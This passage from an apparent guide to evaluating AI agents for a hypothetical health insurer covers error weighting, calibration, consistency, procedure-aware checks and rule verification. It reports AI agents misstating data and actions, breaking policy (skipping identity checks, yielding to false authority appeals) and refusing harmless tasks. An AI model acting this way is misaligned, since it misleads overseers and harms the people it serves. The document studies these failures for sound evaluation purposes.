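Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded AI systems' medical advice by how badly it could hurt a patient. They built 100 cases from questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 actions, good and bad, that a doctor might take in response. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error is more severe the further the action's rating is from 5, but it counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. The scoring gives mild errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24.

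Weights like these can change a score a great deal. In a hypothetical case, a plan should include five actions: three of mild importance, one moderate and one severe. A plan that omits only the severe action includes four of the five, or 80%, but scores only 11 of 35 when the actions are weighted, or 31%.

The team tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, the researchers also scored a doctor who does nothing, and severe harm was possible in 37% of cases. This baseline serves the same purpose as the program that approves everything, but here every system did better than the baseline.

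Some of the omissions may be due more to the test than to the advice. The automated judge often marked an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it, and many of the missing actions were counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. General-purpose models did better when the prompt asked for a complete plan. Still, *IatroBench* (2026) found the same pattern in a separate test of six models. Their average scores were at least 0.79 for harm by omission and at most 0.61 for harm by commission. One of the six, Anthropic's Opus, also did the scoring, which is a reason to trust the overall pattern more than the ranking of the models.

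A confusion matrix does not record most omissions. If the invented agent denies a request without asking the clinic for a missing record, the matrix shows at most a wrong denial. If it approves a scan but overlooks a note saying the patient needs it that day, the matrix shows a correct decision. To score these omissions, the insurer has to list beforehand what a good reviewer would do in each case, as the NOHARM physicians did.

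Researchers do not agree on how much worse a severe error is than a mild one. NOHARM counts a severe error as 24 mild ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives violations by agents a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so a severe violation counts as four mild ones. With NOHARM's weights, an agent that makes one severe error scores worse than one that makes ten mild errors, but with Rabanser and colleagues' weights it scores better. Wu and colleagues chose NOHARM's weights because slightly different ones would have left the ranking of systems nearly unchanged, but that does not show that patients would consider a severe harm 24 times as bad as a mild one. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can make an agent look acceptable even if it does catastrophic harm 1% of the time.

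### Whether the agent knows when it is likely to be wrong

An agent that makes 600 errors in 10,000 decisions is much easier to supervise if it can identify the decisions most likely to be wrong. One way to test whether it can is to have it state its confidence in each decision. Suppose the hypothetical agent does this, with these results.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Wrong decisions | Share right |
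|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7,000 | 70 | 99% |
| 91% | 2,000 | 180 | 91% |
| 65% | 1,000 | 350 | 65% |

This agent is perfectly calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score condenses such a table into one number. For each decision, the evaluator subtracts the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the stated confidence and squares the difference, then averages over all decisions:

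Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

A lower score is better. A decision made with 65% confidence adds 0.12 if it is right and 0.42 if it is wrong. The invented agent scores 0.046. An agent with the same accuracy that stated 94% confidence every time would also be calibrated, but it would score 0.056 because its confidence would not help find the errors. Using confidence to tell right decisions from wrong ones is called discrimination.

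An agent that claimed 99% confidence in every decision would score 0.059, only slightly worse, even though it would be wrong six times as often as that confidence implies. When most decisions are right, even gross overconfidence raises the Brier score very little, so the insurer should also look at the full table.

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents built on 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench but not on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent can thus estimate its average error rate more accurately without getting better at identifying which tasks it got wrong.

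Errors in the answer key also distort these scores. Earlier researchers found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, most agents looked better calibrated, because an agent that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. An insurer whose answer key contains errors will misjudge its agent in the same way.

### Choosing which cases the agent decides

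If the agent's confidence carries information, the insurer can let it decide the requests it is surest of and have staff decide the rest.

| Requests the agent decides | Its errors | Its error rate | Requests passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 600 | 6.0% | 0 |
| The 9,000 with 91% confidence or more | 250 | 2.8% | 1,000 |
| The 7,000 with 99% confidence | 70 | 1.0% | 3,000 |

A vendor could advertise both a 1% error rate and full automation even though its agent achieves them only at different settings. Anyone comparing two agents should look at their error rates at the same share of cases decided, or ask for the full curve of error rate against share of cases decided.

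The agent's error rate falls as it passes more cases to staff, but the insurer's overall error rate may not, because staff make mistakes too. Suppose staff get 15% of the requests they receive wrong. If the agent passes on the 1,000 requests it is least sure of, staff make 150 errors where it would have made 350, and the total drops from 600 to 400. If it passes on 3,000, the total rises to 520, because the agent would have got only 9% of the additional 2,000 wrong. The best cut-off depends on how the agent and staff compare on the same cases, so the insurer has to measure its staff's errors as well.

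### Needless and missed referrals

Escalating a case to a human is also a decision that can be right or wrong. A simple standard is that escalation was needed if the agent would have decided the case wrongly. The insurer can apply this standard only if the agent records a provisional decision on every case it escalates.

| Requests passed on | Needed referrals | Needless referrals | Missed referrals |
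|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 650 | 250 |
| 3,000 | 530 | 2,470 | 70 |

With the smaller number of referrals, the agent misses 42% of the cases it should have referred (250 of 600), and 65% of its referrals are needless. With the larger number, it misses 12%, but 82% of its referrals are needless. Both rates should be reported, because an agent can avoid all missed cases by referring everything, or all needless referrals by referring nothing. Needless referrals also delay patients, and an urgent request has to be answered within 72 hours.

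Some referrals are required no matter how well the agent would have decided. In the WISeR pilot, for example, denials must be referred, so a denial that the agent issues alone counts as a missed referral.

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess when they should decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, poses factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It is similar to the 42% above because both measure how often a model went ahead when a case was beyond its ability.

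In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra guesses somewhat more than GPT-6 Astra. The lowest rate on the firm's list is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

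The rate has to be read together with accuracy, because a model that declined every question would score zero, the best possible rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it fails to get right. A model that knew only 40% of the answers and guessed on 4% of the rest would be wrong on just 2.4% of all questions, but it would leave most questions unanswered.

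These questions also test general knowledge, while an insurer's agent has the patient's file, so the figures aren't error rates for claims. They show how readily a model guesses, which suggests that an insurer should test whether its agent fills gaps in a file with guesses, even if its model is among the most knowledgeable.

### Deciding the same case the same way

AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may approve a request on one run and deny it on the next. Rabanser and colleagues set this randomness to zero wherever a model allowed it, but results still varied across five runs of each task. They mention rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers as possible causes.

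In regulated work, such variation is a fault in itself, because two patients with the same condition and the same policy should get the same answer. People can also exploit it. If an agent has a 20% chance of approving an invalid request on each submission, a clinic that submits the request three times has a 49% chance of at least one approval.

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts. To estimate it, the evaluator runs a task n times, counts the c successes and calculates

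pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose the agent decides one request correctly in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and in five of them every run is a success, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. On a single try the agent's success rate is 83%. Raising that rate to the fourth power gives 48%, but this shortcut overestimates on average, because a lucky set of runs pushes a fourth power up by more than an unlucky set pulls it down. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

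Pass^k can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. If the hypothetical agent had a 94% chance of deciding each request correctly on each run, its pass^4 would be 0.94⁴, or 78%. If it always got the same 94% of requests right and the other 6% wrong, its pass^4 would be 94%.

In Cao and colleagues' test, GPT-5's success rate on the shop's tasks fell from 79% to 58% when it had to succeed in all four tries, a measure called pass^4. Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell from 61% to 31%. These figures include runs that broke the airline's or shop's rules. Without those runs, no agent's pass^4 was above 24%.

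Those models date from 2025. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 newer ones on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in families of four, an original and three variants that need the same skill. Each model tried every task six times, and the researchers estimated how often it would be right on a single try, on four tries at one task, and on four tries at each task in a family.

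| Model | One try | Same task, four tries | Whole family, sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every try must succeed. The five best models averaged 85.8% on the latter, which is the strictest measure.

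The gap is partly due to the sixteen chances to fail, which will lower any score. Opus 5.5 also lost 4.4 points because it refused some harmless tasks. The researchers also kept only tasks that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. People given the original tasks got 91% of them right, fewer than the best models did. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, so the results are more relevant to an agent that reads scanned forms than to one that works from typed notes. On text-only task families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

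Rabanser and colleagues cover the longest period, testing models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They averaged measures of consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, and found that it improved only slightly while accuracy rose a lot. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5, have since been replaced, and all the results come from two benchmarks.

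### Changing one detail

Repeating an identical request tests only whether the agent makes the same decision each time. An evaluator can also change one detail of a case and check whether the decision changes as it should.

Some changes to a case should not alter the agent's decision. The insurer could test this by reordering the documents, writing the dates in another format, changing the patient's name or adding an old, unrelated illness. For NOHARM, specialists read 20 proposed changes to each case and picked ten that should not affect the advice. Every system tested did worse on the altered cases. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well when a tool failed or a database returned its fields in another order, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning.

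Other changes should reverse the decision. If the policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy, the insurer could change the record in a valid request from six weeks to five. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the altered detail, or had accepted a false premise. An agent that has seen thousands of ordinary back-pain requests might make the same mistake with an unusual one.

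A test needs some changes that should alter the decision and some that should not. A program that approves everything passes every test in which the answer should stay the same, because it ignores the file. The insurer can catch this by scoring cases in pairs and counting a pair as correct only if both decisions are right. In 200 pairs where one patient had six weeks of physiotherapy and the other had five, an agent that approved all 400 requests would be right on half the requests and on none of the pairs. The same pairs can show whether the agent's explanation changes with its decision, though that tests the explanation, not the decision.

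Success on one version of a case is only weak evidence of success on the others. In Humanity's First Exam, when one of the twelve best models failed in a family of four tasks, it usually failed on just one and solved the other three on every run. An insurer that tests its agent on one example of each rule will miss many such failures.

### Error rates by group

The insurer also needs to know which patients the errors affect. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 requests come from patients whose records the clinic translated from another language, and 90% of requests are valid both in this group and among the other 8,000.

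| | Original records | Translated records |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Valid requests | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Wrong denials | 290 | 110 |
| Wrong approvals | 190 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Share of valid requests denied | 4.0% | 6.1% |

The agent is equally accurate for both groups, but it wrongly denies patients with translated records 50% more often than patients in the other group. Accuracy is equal only because the agent also approves fewer invalid requests from patients with translated records.

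If the agent makes more errors for some patients because their translated notes leave out details, changing a patient's name or language in the file might not reveal the problem. The agent will treat two otherwise identical files alike, and the gap will appear only in the error counts for real requests.

Making an agent's results equal across two groups on one measure can make them unequal on another. If 70% of one group's requests and 90% of the other's were valid, an agent that was equally good at recognising valid requests in both groups, and equally good at recognising invalid ones, would be wrong in about 11% of its denials to the first group and 33% of its denials to the second, as in the earlier calculation. The insurer would have to decide whether fairness means that valid requests have the same chance of approval in both groups or that denials are equally likely to be correct. The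 first matters most to someone entitled to treatment, because it determines their chance of being wrongly denied.

### Consistent errors

If the invented agent always reads "six sessions" as six weeks, it will make the same wrong decision on every run. Some consistency measures give this a high score. Rabanser and colleagues score a task by (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores 1, the same as one that succeeds on all five. That is reasonable for a measure meant to be independent of accuracy, but a buyer who saw only the consistency score could mistake a repeated error for reliability. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

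Such errors are common in the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra's score in Humanity's First Exam hardly fell when it had to solve each task four times, because when it failed a task once, it nearly always failed it every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from tasks that a model got wrong on all six runs.

Some developers run an agent several times and take the majority decision. This helps with random errors. If the agent has an 80% chance of deciding a request correctly, the majority of five runs will be right 94% of the time. If its chance is 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. If it always misreads the file, all five runs will agree on the wrong decision.

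Asking a different model may not help either. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version had 78 failed runs out of 108, while the other three versions had 11 failed runs in total. Kelly and colleagues had checked that version by hand and found nothing ambiguous in it. An insurer that has one model check another's denials should first test both on cases with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake.

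## Checking whether the agent followed the required procedure

A denial that a clinician reviewed and one that the agent sent without review receive the same accuracy score if both match the reference standard. An evaluator has to check the steps in the trace to tell them apart, but many tests of agents check only the final result.

### Scoring an agent by the final database

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote each task so that the company's policy allows only one final state of that database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she asks to hear both amounts. The agent succeeds if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and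 its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score multiplies two marks, each 0 or 1:

reward = (database matches) × (required information given)

This scoring is fast, needs no human judgement, and lets the agent look things up in any order. Yao and colleagues also acknowledged its main gap, which is that an agent could break the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm and still get full marks.

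The method is weakest when the correct action is to leave the database unchanged. Cao and colleagues describe a task in which a customer falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human representative with a note that called her a Gold member. The database had not changed, so GPT-5 scored 1, although the representative now had a reason to pay her money she was not owed. An insurer that compares only the final status of each request with an answer key can miss similar errors, because the status does not show who approved a denial or what was in the letter to the patient.

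### Comparing what the agent read, did and said

Cao and colleagues' method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, sorts an agent's actions into reading (looking up data), writing (changing a record) and communicating (sending a message). Reading can breach privacy, writing can breach policy, and a message can mislead. The evaluator compares these actions with the policy, the data the agent's tools returned, and one another. These comparisons give four integrity checks, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the formulas, P is the policy, Dₜ is everything the tools have returned by step t, and Mₜ is the agent's message at that step.

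| Check | Formula | A failure at the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | I_pc = 1 if every action satisfies P | The agent sends a denial that no clinician has reviewed |
| Policy faithfulness | I_pf = 1 if the policy claims in every Mₜ ⊆ P | The letter cites an eight-week rule when the policy requires six |
| Execution consistency | I_ec = 1 if actions claimed ↔ actions performed | The agent tells the clinic it has reopened the case but has not |
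| Data faithfulness | I_df = 1 if the data in every Mₜ ⊆ Dₜ | The letter gives a treatment date that appears in no record |

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The arrow requires a match in both directions, so an action fails if the agent took it without reporting it or reported it without taking it. "Faithfulness" here means accuracy to a source, not whether the agent's stated reasons produced its decision.

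One violation voids a success. The benchmark's own score U is multiplied by the four checks and by two more, which ask whether the agent respected the customer's wishes (I_intent) and answered every direct question (I_qf):

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

If any factor is 0, the product is 0. Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right final state but fails one of these checks.

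Three models were run four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. The last two columns give pass^4, the share of tasks in which a model succeeded on all four tries.

| Model and domain | Success | Success, no violation | Pass^4 | Pass^4, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
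| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

The drop from the first column to the second shows that 27% to 78% of successes were corrupt, the range mentioned earlier. The checks also change which model looks better on the shop's tasks, where Mistral beats Kimi by the benchmark's score but loses to it once violations are counted.

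On the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action the policy did not allow, while Kimi most often misstated the policy and Mistral most often gave false data. In one corrupt success, Kimi told a passenger that a flight left at 5 p.m., although its own search had returned 11 p.m.

These rates count poor service as well as rule-breaking, because the last two checks concern service quality. GPT-5 judged every run, including its own. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of each model's, but this review could not find violations that GPT-5 had missed.

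Reading the traces also exposed faults in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a basic-economy ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed. She agreed, but the simulator put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The agent got full marks only because of this error. It would have scored 0 if it had booked the flight, because the answer key specified an unchanged database, even though the task's written criteria required only that the agent leave the original reservation alone. Cao and colleagues' check for execution consistency also wrongly blamed the agent for the missing booking, which was the simulator's fault. The run still deserved to fail, because the agent had earlier transferred the customer after she refused a transfer.

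### Rules taken from the agent's own instructions

*Willful Disobedience* introduced AgentPex, a tool that uses a model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules. For one airline task, it produced 68 rules on what the agent may say and 36 on the order of its steps. It also drafts a plan for the task, and a model grades the agent's trace against the rules and the plan.

Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect τ²-bench scores, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. In one of those 48, a customer asked the agent to find clashes among her seven flight reservations and cancel two, which it did. AgentPex flagged the agent's comment that her itinerary "now makes more sense" because the rules forbade subjective comments. It also flagged the agent's failure to look up the reservations again afterwards, a step that came from the plan AgentPex itself had drafted.

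In 449 of the 723 violations across all of Claude's runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. OpenAI's o4-mini never did this, but in seven instances it changed an account without first checking the customer's identity. An insurer would probably worry most about the missing identity checks, even though o4-mini may look like the safer choice by number of violations.

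### Auditing trades separately from their returns

In finance, the temptation is to judge an agent by the money it makes. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, gave 13 agents a simulated account each and had them trade ten Chinese stocks from March to June 2026. The agents made 3,198 decisions, including decisions to hold. The researchers worked out what each agent had actually bought or sold from the change in its holdings, then applied eight checks:

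- Four checks covered execution. They asked whether the agent had filed a valid report, and whether the quantities in its report, its order and the system's response matched the change in the account.
- Two covered evidence. They asked whether the agent had represented its sources accurately and dealt with the important facts.
- Two covered the account and continuity. They asked whether the agent had stated its holdings correctly and whether its successive judgements about a stock made sense together.

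To avoid hindsight, the important facts were listed without reference to the agent's report, its trade or later prices. At 781 of the 1,070 points where agents traded, or 73%, at least one check found a gap. A gap meant either a confirmed fault or records too thin to tell, though nearly all the evidence gaps were confirmed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best return, 10.8%, and gaps at 68% of its trading points. Qwen3 235B always filed a valid report, but at a quarter of its trading points the report did not match the account. GPT-5.1 made no trades, so there was nothing to audit, and its zero return ranked above those of the agents that lost money.

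The researchers also recalculated the returns without the flagged trades. Removing those with evidence gaps raised the average return by 8.9 percentage points. Removing equal numbers of trades at random raised it by about 5.3 points, and the larger gain was within the range that random removal often produced, so it is not strong evidence that badly supported trades lose money. Risk-adjusted measures of return showed a clearer benefit. The audit would be useful even without this benefit, because a firm cannot supervise its trades if its reports do not match them.

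A newer model, GPT-6 Sol, had no execution or account gaps in a later run, but it had evidence gaps at 41 of its 96 trading points. Bookkeeping errors may be disappearing faster than failures to consider the evidence.

### Four ways to check a rule

The simplest method is to compare the agent's trace with an approved sequence of steps. This suits short, fixed procedures, but it also marks an agent wrong for harmless reordering, such as opening the policy before the medical notes when the list has them the other way round. *AgentLTL* (2026) checked whole sequences and the order of pairs of steps separately. Every model did worst on whole sequences, but largely the same traces failed both checks, so harmless reordering was probably not the main cause of the low scores.

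An executable check is a program that tests only what must hold on any acceptable path. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write such checks in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. A rule against giving a refund before a policy check becomes

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The rule is satisfied if a check happens before any refund, or if no refund ever happens. The program reads the trace step by step and always gives the same result for the same trace. It can also run while the agent is working and block a refund before it goes out. But it can apply only rules whose terms appear in its data. For τ²-bench, the researchers wrote 37 rules that a program could decide from the agent's tool calls and left out those that depended on facts in the database.

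A logical solver is a program that searches for a case meeting a set of conditions or proves that none exists, so it can test the checks themselves. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn a manual into checks and, separately, into a formal description of the steps the manual allows. The solver then looks for a sequence of steps that passes the checks but violates the description, or the reverse. If it finds one, at least one of the two translations is wrong. It can't detect a misreading that both translations share. *Soteria* (2026) applies a similar tool to the agent's plan, to prove before the agent starts that no path through the plan breaks a rule.

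Checking rules such as the ban on subjective comments requires reading the text, and most evaluators use an automated judge for this. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since AgentPex's grading cost about two cents per trace, which would be $190 a month for the invented insurer's 10,000 requests. But a judge makes errors and may grade the same trace differently on another day. *Willful Disobedience* recommends using programs to check the rules they can decide and judges to check the rest, which would suit an insurer well.

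### One coverage rule as a program

Suppose the invented insurer covers a back scan after six weeks of physiotherapy and has this rule for denials: "If the file shows less than six weeks, ask the clinic for missing records and allow two days for a reply. A clinician must then review the file before a denial goes out." An executable check could compare the times at which these steps happened:

```
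asked    = when the agent requested the records
ready    = when the clinic replied, or asked + 2 days,
           whichever came first
reviewed = when a clinician last reviewed the file before the denial
sent     = when the denial went out

PASS if asked, reviewed and sent all exist
     and asked <= ready <= reviewed < sent
```

Here is how it would score four denials.

| Trace | Records requested | Clinic replied | Clinician reviewed | Denial sent | Result |
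|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mon 9:00 | No reply | Wed 10:00 | Wed 10:30 | Pass |
| B | Mon 9:00 | No reply | Mon 9:30 | Wed 10:30 | Fail |
| C | Mon 9:00 | Mon 15:00 | Mon 16:00 | Mon 16:05 | Pass |
| D | Never | – | Mon 9:30 | Mon 9:35 | Fail |

Traces A and C take different paths, and both pass. Trace B fails because the clinician reviewed the file before the clinic's two days had passed. A programmer who overlooked the word "then" would check only that a review came before the denial, so trace B would pass.

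Models often make mistakes when translating written policies into rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model draft rules from τ²-bench's policies, and 29 of the 79 airline drafts and 7 of the 53 shop drafts had structural defects. One shop rule was supposed to make the agent identify the customer before doing anything else. The draft blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past that step.

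Another draft rule said the opposite of the policy it came from. A phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the draft forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rule to recorded runs that had succeeded, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Any insurer with old traces can run the same test, but it finds only rules that are too strict. It would not catch a missing rule like the one in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), where a model's version of the airline policy passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests and failed the other because it left out a ban on paying for flight changes with travel certificates. To find a missing rule, the insurer needs traces with known violations, such as trace B.

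Some policy sentences have more than one reasonable translation into rules. The airline's policy requires the customer to confirm changes, but one confirmation might cover a single change or a whole batch. Under the stricter reading, 66% of the attempted changes by Yu and colleagues' unguarded agent broke a rule, compared with 37% under the looser reading. Before comparing two agents' violation rates, an overseer should make sure that both evaluators read the policy the same way.

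Mathematical proof does not remove the problem. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a formal specification of each rule, then a program and a proof that the program matches the specification. If the specification omits "then", the proof will hold and trace B will still pass. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the same limitation in rule engines for eligibility rules with exceptions to exceptions. Language models often misapply these rules when the exceptions go three levels deep. A rule engine applies the rules exactly as encoded, but it cannot guarantee that the encoding matches the law.

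Health insurers have begun to translate coverage documents in this way. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system whose rules use yes-or-no facts about a procedure. One rule marks a procedure as covered virtual care if it is telemedicine, happens in real time, uses audio and video, and takes place at home, outside a medical facility. The facts come from the procedure's description, so such a rule could not check whether a particular patient had finished physiotherapy. Human reviewers make the coverage decision.

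A correct program can also lack the facts it needs. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) study actions that look proper but break a policy because of something the agent cannot see. The insurer's trace might show that a clinician reviewed a denial but not whether the clinician was licensed to do so, so the check would also need the licence register.

### Which violations matter

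Agents rarely follow every rule, and many of their violations do no harm. When Xiao and colleagues applied their checks to 4,464 τ²-bench traces, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks on all four tries, depending on the domain, but none on all four without a violation. The main cause was a formatting rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which 97% to 99% of its successful traces broke. Excluding that rule raised its violation-free score from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. A buyer who saw only the zero would not know how well the agent followed the other rules.

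Grading violations by severity is better than ignoring them, but each rule needs its own severity grade. Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method treats all violations equally, and they suggest weighting violations by risk. AgentPex already weights its groups of rules 3, 2 or 1 and caps the final score at the lowest score in any critical group. But it places all rules about what the agent says in a critical group, so in the run with the seven reservations, remarks about style limited the final score to 85 out of 100.

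Suppose the invented insurer sorts its agent's 9,400 correct decisions by the worst violation in each. In 40, no clinician reviewed the denial. In another 110, the agent did not give the clinic its two days. In 2,900, the agent only departed from the standard wording of a letter.

| Violations that void a decision | Correct decisions left | Share of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,400 | 94.0% |
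| Missing clinician review | 9,360 | 93.6% |
| Missing review or missing wait | 9,250 | 92.5% |
| Any violation | 6,350 | 63.5% |

The last row makes the agent look unfit because of its letter-writing, while the first row hides the 40 patients whose denials no clinician saw. The insurer should publish the count at each level of severity so that readers can see both problems.

The insurer should also set the severity levels before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to call its agent's most frequent violation minor. The levels should reflect the harm a violation could do, even if it did none this time, as with the skipped calculator. The law already settles some cases, such as the clinician's review that WISeR requires for every denial. If a rule turns out to protect nothing, the insurer can delete it from the agent's instructions, which is more honest than keeping it and overlooking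 the breaches.

Violation rates also depend on test conditions. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) put agents under several kinds of social pressure and found that those that kept completing their tasks often broke many more rules to do so. Appeals to authority triggered violations most reliably. The insurer could test for this with a simulated caller who tells the agent that the medical director has already waived the clinician's review.

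## Checking whether the stated reasoning is valid and is the real reason

A program can confirm that a clinician reviewed a denial before it went out, but not that the denial letter gives good reasons. Suppose the invented insurer's agent refuses a back scan, and its letter gives the reason that the patient completed only five of the six weeks of physiotherapy the policy requires. If the letter matches the patient's file and the policy, the reasoning is valid. But if the agent approves otherwise identical requests from another clinic whose patients also completed five weeks, the missing week cannot be the whole reason for the refusal, and the letter is unfaithful even though everything in it is true.

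An agent's stated reason can be its real reason and still be wrong. For example, an agent may approve a scan because it misread "six sessions" as six weeks, and then report that reason accurately. An evaluator can check whether the reasoning is valid by reading one trace alongside the file. Checking whether it is the agent's real reasoning usually means running the agent again on a changed file.

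### Checking a trace claim by claim

To check validity, the evaluator splits the trace into claims small enough to be true or false, and compares each claim with whatever it is based on. The trace for the refused scan might contain four such claims.

| Claim in the trace | What the evaluator compares it with |
|---|---|
| The policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy before a back scan | The cited rule |
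| The patient attended from 3 March to 7 April | The evidence in the file |
| That is five weeks | The arithmetic |
| The patient therefore does not meet the requirement | The steps before it |

An agent's reasoning can fail even when every claim in its trace passes. Suppose the policy waives its physiotherapy requirement for patients with leg weakness, and the clinic's notes mention leg weakness. If the agent never mentions the weakness, its trace may contain nothing false but still omit the fact that decides the case. So the evaluator also needs a list of the facts and rules that a sound trace must address, drawn up without looking at the trace.

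Huang and colleagues constructed two stroke-risk traces that reach the same correct score, though the reasoning in one is unsound. This method exposes four faults in the unsound trace, each through a different comparison.

| Step in the unsound trace | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Gives no points for age after confusing it with weight and creatinine | The evidence: the note gives the age as 58 |
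| Never applies the rule for ages 65 to 74 | A required rule is missing |
| Infers high blood pressure from raised creatinine | The inference: one does not establish the other, and the note states the diagnosis |
| Treats vascular disease and sex as a single rule | The cited rules list them separately |

The four errors are not equally serious, though Huang and colleagues call them all critical. Merging two rules does no harm if the agent still applies both, but confusing age with weight could give an older patient the wrong score. The researchers' system, TRUST, breaks a trace into linked steps and has programs, AI models and human experts vote on each step. It judged traces with 72.4% accuracy, better than the methods they compared it with, but more than a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong.

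### How well automated checkers find bad steps

Most tests of step-level checkers use mathematics, where people can usually agree on which step is wrong. The checker reads a worked solution and must identify the first faulty step, or accept the solution if there is none. *PRISM* (2026) instructs a model to do this by judging each step's logic, arithmetic and consistency with the problem, and to mark as wrong any later step that depends on a wrong one. The first error matters because it is the one to repair. If the agent misread the dates of the physiotherapy, changing its subtraction would not help, because the subtraction itself may be correct.

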